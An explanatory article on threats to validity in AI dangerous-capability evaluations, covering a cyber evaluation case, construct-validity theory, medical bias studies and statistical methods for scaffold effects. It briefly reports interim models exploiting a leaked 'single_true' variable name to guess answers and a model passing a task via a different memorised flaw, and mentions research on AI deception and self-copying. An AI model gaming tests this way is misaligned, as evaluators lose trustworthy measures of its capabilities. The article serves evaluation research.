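# Ranking threats to validity in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models by their measured effects

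## What a dangerous-capability evaluation claims and how the claim can fail

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as disabling a power grid or making a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on new models before release, and independent laboratories and government bodies run their own. In some evaluations, the model works on a task alone. In others, called uplift trials, researchers compare people who have AI help with people who do not. The results matter because developers and regulators require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI first published its set of thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

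The developer uses the score to judge whether the model could cause harm outside the test. That judgment takes several inferences, any of which can be wrong. A threat to validity is a specific way the conclusion drawn from a result could be wrong.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evaluation behind that judgement, which is based on a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how. OpenAI considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system costing billions of dollars. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise,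 time, money or effort an attacker needs. It also considered attacks that Astra might start without being asked.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a number, and words like "many" and "hardened" leave much to judgement.

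OpenAI used three benchmarks to test Astra. ExploitBench supplies 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each into a working attack. ExploitGym has 869 similar challenges across ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In SRE-Bench, the model must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a real browser and a real operating system in a lab.

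Every score also depends on the configuration, meaning the model version, the prompt, the scorer, the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops) and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write on one task). For the expert-led tests, OpenAI used Codex, its standard scaffold for coding, on the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The prompt gave Astra little more than a goal, and the experts could step in for safety and validation but could not contribute ideas. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limited tokens but not time. A challenge counted as solved only if Astra retrieved a secret string from the target and an AI judge confirmed that Astra had used the intended flaw.

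Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. It solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench problems when given four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours and took over the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from Sol's 34, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems slightly inconsistent with OpenAI's browser result. The two groups may have used different targets or configurations, or they may mean different things by "hardened". The discrepancy matters because the threshold depends on that word.

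On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), released on September 1, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. By then the company had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and it planned to offer the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first.

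### From the score to the ability

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the measurement (a number), the evaluation (what the number means in context) and the claim that someone builds on it. The wider the gap between what the evaluators measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. Astra's perfect score on 41 known flaws is a measurement. One might infer from it, with the gap widening at each step, a general ability to write attacks, then an ability that extends to unknown flaws in well-protected systems, then a real prospect of severe harm, and finally a need for particular safeguards.

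Research on inferring an ability from a test score begins with Cronbach and Meehl (1955), *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and takes test performance to reflect. In an AI evaluation, the construct is the ability the evaluation should measure, such as the ability to exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems. Construct validity is how far a score supports conclusions about that ability. Cronbach and Meehl argued that testers have to investigate it whenever they lack an outside criterion, or a defined body of content, that they accept as fully adequate. Dangerous capabilities are an extreme case, because the only fully adequate criterion for a bioweapons evaluation, for example, would be a bioweapon.

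A tester can instead gather different kinds of evidence and see whether they agree. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People had reason to trust a column of mercury because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, then found it more regular than touch, and eventually had a theory that explained why. Relying on a single measure is called mono-method bias, a term that Trochim, in *Threats to Construct Validity*, takes from the psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. OpenAI's mix of benchmarks, expert-led tests and outside testers offers some protection against this bias, but less if the tests share a flaw, such as a weak scaffold, because they can then agree and all be wrong.

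Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), divided the ways a score can misrepresent a construct into two kinds. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A clear example from biology is ProtocolQA, a set of questions based on published laboratory protocols with errors planted in them. OpenAI tested Astra on 108 of these questions. Batalis, in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), points out that spotting errors added to a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. In a real failed experiment, nobody has planted the error, and the account of what happened may be incomplete.

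Messick's other category is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in score caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too easy. In one OpenAI test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to find those that bind to a target, but was not told how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was exactly one from a variable name in the test environment containing the phrase "single_true". Similarly, Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to its questioners' unconscious cues.

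Contamination, where a model's training data included the test material or something close to it, has the same effect. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been working on, recalled a different published flaw, and gained control through that one. This made its perfect score suspect, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than Sol on the new set, and used two unknown flaws, which supports the conclusion that it was much the stronger attacker.

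Construct-irrelevant variance can also make a test too hard. A model that refuses to answer a biology question scores zero on it, even if it knows the answer. Whether the refusal is irrelevant depends on the claim, and Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Refusals distort the score if the claim is about what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards, but they should count if the claim is about what an ordinary user can get from the finished product.

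### Causes, and results that travel

A second tradition grew out of experiments in education. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguished internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment) from external validity (which populations, settings and measures the effect generalises to) and listed 12 threats to them. Cook and Campbell expanded the two types to four in 1979. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, gave the four their current definitions and insisted that validity is a property of inferences, not of tests. The same benchmark can therefore support one conclusion and fail to support another.

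Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things vary together, and how strongly. On Sandbox Bench, a test built around software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. Their results clearly differ, but with so few targets the size of the difference is uncertain.

Internal validity concerns whether the presumed cause produced the difference. One of Campbell and Stanley's threats to it, instrumentation, is a change in the measuring instrument or the scorers. Between the system cards for Sol and Astra, OpenAI adjusted ExploitBench's scoring and the infrastructure it ran on, which raised scores slightly. Comparing Astra's new score with Sol's old one would therefore credit the model with a gain that came partly from changes to the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further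 threats in uplift trials, including participants in the no-AI group who use AI anyway and developers who update the model halfway through.

The third type is construct validity, which Shadish and colleagues extended to cover the people and settings in a study as well as its measures. If a trial's "novices" are actually biology graduates, they are mislabeled even if every measurement is accurate.

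External validity is how far a result holds for other people, models, tasks, settings and times. After Astra's first successful browser attack, the experts discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Few evaluators can check external validity this directly. In biology, they have to use safe stand-ins, and performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real thing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats this difficulty as unavoidable.

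### From the ability to the harm

A model that fully has a dangerous capability may still not bring anyone much closer to causing a catastrophe. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder, to which AI adds some rungs. A state laboratory already has most of the other rungs, while a lone novice may lack materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so the same test result can mean quite different levels of risk for the two. CSIS reports that non-experts with a frontier model did better than people with only the internet at writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but that a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which tested models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work.

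The threat model can also be wrong. OpenAI's biology tests for novices focus on laboratory troubleshooting because the company hypothesises that hands-on skill is one of the main bottlenecks. If the main bottleneck is something else, such as obtaining materials, even a flawless test of troubleshooting would be a poor measure of the danger.

### Which way the error points

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score better elicitation would have produced. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if the evaluation uses an easy proxy task, which the model can pass without being able to do the real one.

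The two errors have different consequences. Campbell and Stanley described a school principal who could make a mistake by keeping an old textbook when the new one is better, or by adopting a new one that is no better. They advised weighing the harm of each mistake against its probability. A developer that misses a dangerous capability may release a model without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm wastes time and hinders legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some defensive security work.

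Whether a score is high or low also determines what it can prove. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect its function, given about half of the measurements. This is easier than designing something new, so OpenAI takes a low score as a sign that the more dangerous ability is limited. That reasoning is sound as long as the elicitation was good. A high score would be much weaker evidence that the model has the more dangerous ability.

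OpenAI describes its evaluations in general as a "lower bound" on what its models can do, since better prompts, longer runs or another scaffold might bring out more. This is right about elicitation, but it doesn't account for errors that raise scores. For example, a score of 100% inflated by contamination is not a lower bound on a model's ability to attack unfamiliar software. Near a threshold, the direction of an error can determine whether a model's score crosses it. On a set of questions about tacit laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% when refusals were counted as failures and 90% when they were counted as successes.

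### Noise, bias and the size of an effect

Repeating an evaluation reduces noise but not bias. Noise is random variation between runs, as when the same model succeeds at a task once and then fails it. Bias shifts every run in the same direction. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent runs, the standard error of its measured success rate (the typical size of the random error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a 50% success rate, this is 10 percentage points with 25 runs and 2.5 with 400. Suppose a poor scaffold has also lowered the rate by 15 points. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, so increasing the runs from 25 to 400 reduces it only from about 18 points to about 15, and further runs would barely reduce it.

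Repeating runs doesn't remove all the noise, because the tasks are themselves a sample. If Sandbox Bench's 22 targets were a random draw from all similar software, Astra's 10 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 65% (a 95% interval). More runs on the same 22 targets would narrow that range only partly, and narrowing it further would require new targets.

An effect size is how much a result changes when one factor changes, together with the uncertainty in that estimate. Researchers report it in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 people complete a task without AI and 40 of 100 complete it with AI. The difference is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which is 2, so people with AI were twice as likely to succeed. The odds ratio is the same calculation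 using odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 40/60 (0.67) with AI and 20/80 (0.25) without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.7.

An odds ratio makes the same result sound more dramatic than a ratio of success rates does. In the virus-protocol study that CSIS cites, people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of success of people with only the internet. If 5% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that would mean about 20% succeeded with AI, roughly four times the rate. If half of the internet-only group had succeeded, it would mean about 82% succeeded with AI, only 1.6 times the rate.

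## How threats are ranked today and how well experts guess their size

Evaluators don't have the time or money to address every threat to validity, so they must choose which to address first. Effect sizes would help, because a flaw that shifts scores by 20 percentage points deserves more attention than one that shifts them by 2. But current guidance mostly lists threats or relies on expert ratings, and does not rank threats by measured effect.

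### Checklists, ratings and reporting templates

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The benchmarks cover general subjects such as reasoning and code generation, so the findings apply only indirectly to dangerous-capability evaluations. The review led to a checklist with eight headings of equal standing: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

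Bean and colleagues report how common some weaknesses are. For example, only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only about half came with any evidence of construct validity. But a common flaw may change scores less than a rare one. One item on the checklist is to measure how much format constraints change a model's performance, but it gives no typical figure. Even recognising a benchmark's features was hard. On 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

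Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) study a subject closer to dangerous capabilities in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of properties that might lead developers to lose control of an AI system, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three raters judged each study's construct validity, external validity and content validity (how fully it covers the property). They chose the middle rating, "proceed with caution", 78.7% of the time, so the ratings give little basis for ranking anything. A single rating of "insufficient" on any type of validity makes a study "speculative", and the ratings don't measure how wrong a result might be.

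All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 judgements. Fleiss' kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, though a measure better suited to such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The raters may have seen the same AI-written critiques of the studies before scoring them, which could have brought their scores closer together. The verdict on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) would also change with the raters' strictness, from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring.

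Reporting templates list what evaluators should disclose. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) drew up a template from a review of 52 papers and refined it through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The interviews showed which items people found essential and which were merely useful. This roughly ranks the items by their importance to readers, but an essential item might still have little effect on scores.

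Reuel and colleagues also applied the template to about 100,000 published results. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the token limit. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This second figure is the closest any of the three works comes to a measured effect. But it combines every difference between the organisations' setups, along with noise, so a designer can't tell from it which difference to worry about.

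### A test of expert judgement

Designers who lack measurements have to rely on judgement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested expert judgement on one important result, that of the laboratory trial with 153 participants. Before the results came in, the institute asked 77 people what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, whose past predictions have proved unusually accurate. The median forecast was 12% for novices with only the internet and 27% for those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, with no statistically significant difference between them.

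The trial's results are uncertain because only about five people succeeded without AI and about four with it. Still, a 95% interval for the group with AI runs from about 2% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The interval for the internet-only group reaches about 14%, so the forecast of 12% may have been close to the true rate.

The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The biosecurity experts came next, and the virologists did worst, with medians of 30% and 40%, although they presumably knew the laboratory work best. But most of the virologists' error was about how well novices would do without AI. Their two medians were 10 percentage points apart, compared with 8 for the superforecasters. In relative terms, they expected a smaller benefit from AI than the superforecasters did, an increase of a third rather than a doubling.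 A gap between medians is only a rough guide to the benefit that individual forecasters expected. The virologists' larger errors are therefore weak evidence that they were worse at judging how much AI helps.

The order of the groups is also uncertain. The difference closest to significance was between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's (p = 0.065, meaning a gap this large would arise about 6.5% of the time if the groups did not differ). Comparing the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave p-values of 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without it. Parry and colleagues also redrew the sample of forecasters many times at random, and the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the redraws. They call the order robust, which seems generous, since it may have changed in nearly a quarter of them.

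The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters did regard such trials as relevant to the risk, since their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so either could be the reason.

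This study shows that people who know a subject well can still guess badly about an evaluation in it. It can't show how often experts guess badly or in which direction, because all 77 people were predicting the same event. If many of them shared a mistaken belief, it would push their errors the same way, and surveying more people would not help. Parry and colleagues mention that AI's benchmark scores have tended to outpace forecasters' expectations, which is an error in the opposite direction. A designer therefore can't correct intuitive guesses with a fixed rule such as halving every expected effect. The forecasters were also predicting the benefit of AI, and someone who is bad at that might be better at predicting how much a change of scaffold moves a score, although predictions about scaffolds have failed too.

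### How medicine measured its threats

Medical researchers have been measuring threats to the validity of their trials since at least 1995. They collect many meta-analyses, each pooling trials of similar treatments for the same condition. Within each meta-analysis, they compare the results of trials that have a certain flaw with the results of those that don't, and then average the differences across the meta-analyses.

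Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, measured how methodological flaws affected the results of 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. In trials with inadequate allocation concealment, the people enrolling patients could find out which group the next patient would join, so a doctor could steer healthier patients towards the new treatment. These trials exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%. Trials that were not double-blind, in which patients or staff could know who was getting which treatment, exaggerated it by 17%. Trials that excluded participants after randomisation did not report larger effects, though Schulz and colleagues warned that incomplete reporting might have hidden a difference. On these figures, concealment should have been the first priority for anyone designing a trial in 1995.

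Later researchers usually report a ratio of odds ratios, which is the odds ratio in flawed trials divided by the odds ratio in sound ones. By convention, an odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment helped, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the flaw made the treatment look better than it was. An exaggeration of 41% corresponds to a ratio of 0.59. If sound trials find an odds ratio of 0.80, a flaw of that size would lower it to 0.47, while a flaw with a ratio of 0.92 would lower it only to 0.74.

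Three larger analyses followed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 24 studies like Schulz's. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) made new comparisons among 1,153 trials. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) drew on 41 studies. The table gives their ratios of odds ratios, with 95% intervals where available.

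| Flaw | Schulz and colleagues | Page and colleagues | Moustgaard and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor allocation concealment | 0.59 | 0.90 (0.84–0.97) | – | 0.92 (0.88–0.97) |
| No double-blinding | 0.83 | 0.92 (0.74–1.14) | 1.02 (0.90–1.13) | – |
| Patients not blinded, subjective or patient-reported outcomes | – | 0.51 (0.25–1.08), converted from another scale | 0.91 (0.61–1.34) | 0.36 (0.28–0.48) |
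| Outcome assessors not blinded, subjective outcomes | – | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

The estimated effect of poor concealment shrank from 41% to about 10%. The 41% figure came from a single field of medicine, which may explain part of the difference. In the 2024 analysis, lack of blinding had the largest effects, and poor concealment had much smaller ones. The 1995 ranking therefore had the order wrong, at least for trials with subjective outcomes.

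Page and colleagues found that poor concealment exaggerated effects by about 20% when outcomes were subjective, but hardly at all when they were objective, such as death. Something similar may hold for AI evaluations. Blinding the graders probably matters more when experts grade written plans than when the model has to retrieve a secret string.

The estimates for blinding still conflict. Moustgaard and colleagues found no average effect. They suggested that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they advised trial designers to keep blinding. Their method compares separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. The 0.36 from Wang and colleagues appears to be based on a study that avoided this problem by comparing blinded and unblinded patients within the same trials. That study's result, as reported by Page and colleagues,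 converts to exactly 0.36. But it may not apply to medicine in general, because Page and colleagues report a much larger bias in acupuncture trials than in others.

Counting how many studies find a significant effect is a poor way to estimate its size. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* reviewed 80 such studies. It reports that 11 of 18 found a significant association between poor concealment and larger effects for yes-or-no outcomes, but only five of 15 did for a lack of double-blinding. These counts don't establish which flaw is worse, because a small study can miss a large effect and a large study can detect a trivial one.

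Some threats had no estimate. Two decades of medical research had produced estimates for flaws that reviewers can identify from a trial's published report, but Page and colleagues found no study that measured the bias from faulty measurement instruments. Faulty instruments are one of the most basic threats to construct validity and the closest medical counterpart to a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

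### Randomised and non-randomised estimates in social science

Economists instead checked a cheaper method against a better one. In 1986, Robert LaLonde took the results of a randomised trial of the National Supported Work programme, an American employment scheme, and tested whether standard statistical methods could reproduce them without randomisation. His conclusion was sharply negative. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) is more moderate, concluding that such methods sometimes succeed and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they are likely to.

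In *Three Conditions under Which Experiments and Observational Studies Produce Comparable Causal Estimates*, Cook, Shadish and Wong (2008) looked at 12 comparisons in which the randomised and non-randomised studies shared a treatment group and differed only in the comparison group. Three tested regression discontinuity, a method for programmes that admit people on one side of a cutoff, such as a test score. Researchers compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Near the cutoff, the estimates were quite close to those from the experiments. Cook and colleagues still preferred experiments, partly because experiments give more precise estimates.

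This work is less useful than the medical studies for ranking flaws, but more useful for deciding when a cheaper test is good enough. An AI developer faces that question whenever it uses a written biology test in place of a laboratory trial. In social science, the answer depended on how the cheaper study was designed, so a single failure like LaLonde's would be a poor reason to dismiss every cheaper test.

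Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) criticised many of the earlier comparisons because the randomised and non-randomised studies differed in more than how people were assigned. They argued that a non-randomised study should be compared with what would have happened if the same people had been randomly assigned to the same conditions, with the same measures at the same time and place. Nobody can observe that directly, because a person can't go through a programme twice under different assignment rules. AI evaluators, however, can run the same model on the same tasks twice and change only the scaffold.

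## How to measure the effect of a single evaluation choice

Evaluators can measure many threats to validity directly because they can rerun a model on the same tasks. In the basic experiment, they keep the model, tasks and scoring fixed, change one factor, and record how much the score changes. Most of the effort goes into separating that change from noise and making sure that nothing else differed between runs.

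### A matched comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a new scaffold raises a model's score on 40 hacking tasks (the numbers are invented). The model attempts each task five times with the old scaffold and five times with the new one, with the same prompt and token budget. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the old success rate from the new one. If the model's successes on a task rose from two in five to four in five, the difference is 40 percentage points. The effect of the scaffold is the average difference across all the tasks. If the overall success rate rose from 40% to 55%, the effect is 15 percentage points.

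The standard error of the effect is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences across tasks and *n* is the number of tasks, not attempts. If *s* is 30 points, the standard error is 30/√40, or 4.7 points, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 5 to 25 points.

The formula counts tasks rather than attempts because attempts at the same task are correlated. A model that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again, so five attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of five tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this kind of correlation tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

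Matching, by contrast, reduces the standard error, because some tasks are hard with either scaffold and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, comparing the two averages as if they came from different tasks would give a standard error of 7.8 points, and the interval would include zero. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would give 4.9 points, which is close to the correct figure only because the errors from ignoring the matching and ignoring the correlation between attempts at the same task roughly cancel.

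Matching answers by question changed a conclusion in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), an experiment on general safety benchmarks such as tests of social bias. Scores were 0.8 points lower with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, than without a scaffold. The interval for this difference ran from −1.7 to +0.2 when calculated as if all answers were independent, but from −1.2 to −0.2, which excludes zero, when each question's answers were kept together.

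Gringras used a bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, includes every attempt at each drawn task under both settings, and recalculates the effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. Python libraries such as *evalci* (2026) automate paired and clustered comparisons. Many dangerous-capability evaluations have fewer than a few hundred tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula usually makes intervals too narrow at that size, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives.

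As with Sandbox Bench, running more attempts per task reduces the standard error only to a limit. In the example, raising the number of attempts per task from five to 20 would cut the standard error from 4.7 to about 3.3 points, but unlimited attempts would cut it only to 2.7, because the scaffold helps more on some tasks than on others.

That remainder matters only if the claim extends beyond the 40 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises this work, points out that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. In the scaffold example, the standard error for these 40 tasks alone would be 3.9 points. Claims about dangerous capabilities almost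 always concern the wider population, so they need the larger standard error.

An evaluator can also work out in advance which effects an experiment could detect. Miller's formula for the smallest effect that a matched comparison will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²<sub>A</sub>/*K* + σ²<sub>B</sub>/*K*)/*n*)

Here ω² is the variance between tasks in the true difference, σ²<sub>A</sub> and σ²<sub>B</sub> are the variances between repeated attempts under the two settings, and *K* is the number of attempts per task. With Miller's illustrative values (1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for the other two), the smallest effect that 198 tasks can reveal is 13.2 points with one attempt per task and 7.5 points with ten. With the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, the same values give about 29 and 17 points, so an evaluation that small can confirm a large threat but will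 often miss a moderate one.

### Making sure that only one factor changed

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general office and research tasks. All three were meant to have the same tools, but the simplest kept its original web browser while the other two used a search tool. Any difference between the simplest scaffold and the others therefore combines the effects of scaffold and tools. Similarly, Gringras notes that each scaffold came with its own internal prompts, so the measured effect includes the effect of those prompts.

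Crashes can also distort a comparison. A software fault interrupted many of Starace's runs, mostly with the two more complex scaffolds. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points when crashed runs counted as failures and 28 points when Starace excluded them. A crash should count as a failure if the scaffold caused it, because it is then part of the scaffold's effect, but should be excluded if it came from a fault in the connection to the model's provider. Evaluators should decide how to treat crashes before they see the results.

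A null test can catch some of these problems. The evaluator compares a setting with itself, so that the true difference is zero, and checks that the method finds no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, and the method it adapts also used positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of AI judges that score other models' answers, includes a null test in which twelve systems were sampled again under identical settings. Anand also found that 99.8% of the repeated judgements were at first just copies, because the software connecting to the judges had stored the first answer and kept returning it. Anand would otherwise have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

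### Changing several factors at once

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a second factor. Suppose a new scaffold adds 2 points with a small token budget and 20 points with a large one. An evaluator who tested it only with the small budget would conclude that it has little effect. The 18-point difference between the two effects is the interaction between scaffold and budget.

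A factorial design tests every combination of settings to reveal interactions between them. Gringras tested six models with and without three scaffolds on four benchmarks, giving every question to every model under every setting, which produced about 60,000 scored answers. One scaffold splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate calls of the model and combines the answers. Averaged over models, it barely changed scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

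Interactions take more runs to measure than average effects. With two factors at two settings each and equal runs per combination, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a factor's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many runs. The number of combinations also doubles with each added two-setting factor, so five such factors make 32 combinations.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept either a factorial design or a single scaffold for all models. Using a single scaffold requires fewer runs and keeps scaffold differences from affecting how the models rank, but the ranking applies only to that scaffold.

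### Showing that a factor does not matter

A designer also needs to know which threats to ignore, and a non-significant result from a small experiment isn't enough to show that a threat is negligible. In equivalence testing, the effect is presumed to matter unless the data show otherwise. The designer first sets a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between minus and plus that margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

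Gringras set the margin at 2 points, judging this the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release a model. Averaged over the benchmarks, ReAct was equivalent to using no scaffold, even though its effect of −0.8 points was statistically significant, so the effect was probably real but too small to matter. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer was also equivalent on average, but it lowered scores by 7.6 points on a test of social bias and raised them by 4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent. A factor can therefore pass an equivalence test on average and still matter a good deal in particular cases.

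In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the margin should depend on how close the score is to the capability threshold. A 5-point effect is harmless if the score is 40 points below the threshold, but not if it is 3 points below. Equivalence is hard to show with a small evaluation. With 41 tasks, ten attempts at each and Miller's illustrative values, an evaluator would need a margin of about 17 points to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the factor had no effect.

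### Splitting the variation among its sources

A matched comparison measures the effect of one change, such as replacing scaffold A with scaffold B. A designer may also want to know how much scores typically vary with the choice of scaffold, prompt or tasks. A generalizability study estimates this by splitting the variation in scores among its sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory behind such studies in 1972, originally for tests of people.

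The method treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an amount each for the model, the task, the prompt and the scaffold, amounts for their interactions, and random variation between runs. The variance of each amount is called a variance component. The table gives invented components for attempts scored 0 or 100. They add up to 2,500, the total variance when half of all attempts succeed. Averaging over *T* tasks, *P* prompts, *S* scaffolds and *R* runs of each combination divides a component by the number in the last column of its row.

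| Source of variation | Variance component | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 200 | – |
| Task | 1,000 | *T* |
| Prompt | 10 | *P* |
| Scaffold | 60 | *S* |
| Model × task | 300 | *T* |
| Model × prompt | 10 | *P* |
| Model × scaffold | 80 | *S* |
| Model × task × prompt × scaffold | 240 | *T* × *P* × *S* |
| Repeated runs | 600 | *T* × *P* × *S* × *R* |

For simplicity, the example sets all other interactions to zero.

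The reliability coefficient measures how well the evaluation ranks models, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). It is the variance between models divided by that variance plus the error variance:

reliability = V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

V<sub>error</sub> = V<sub>model×task</sub>/*T* + V<sub>model×prompt</sub>/*P* + V<sub>model×scaffold</sub>/*S* + V<sub>four-way</sub>/(*T* × *P* × *S*) + V<sub>runs</sub>/(*T* × *P* × *S* × *R*)

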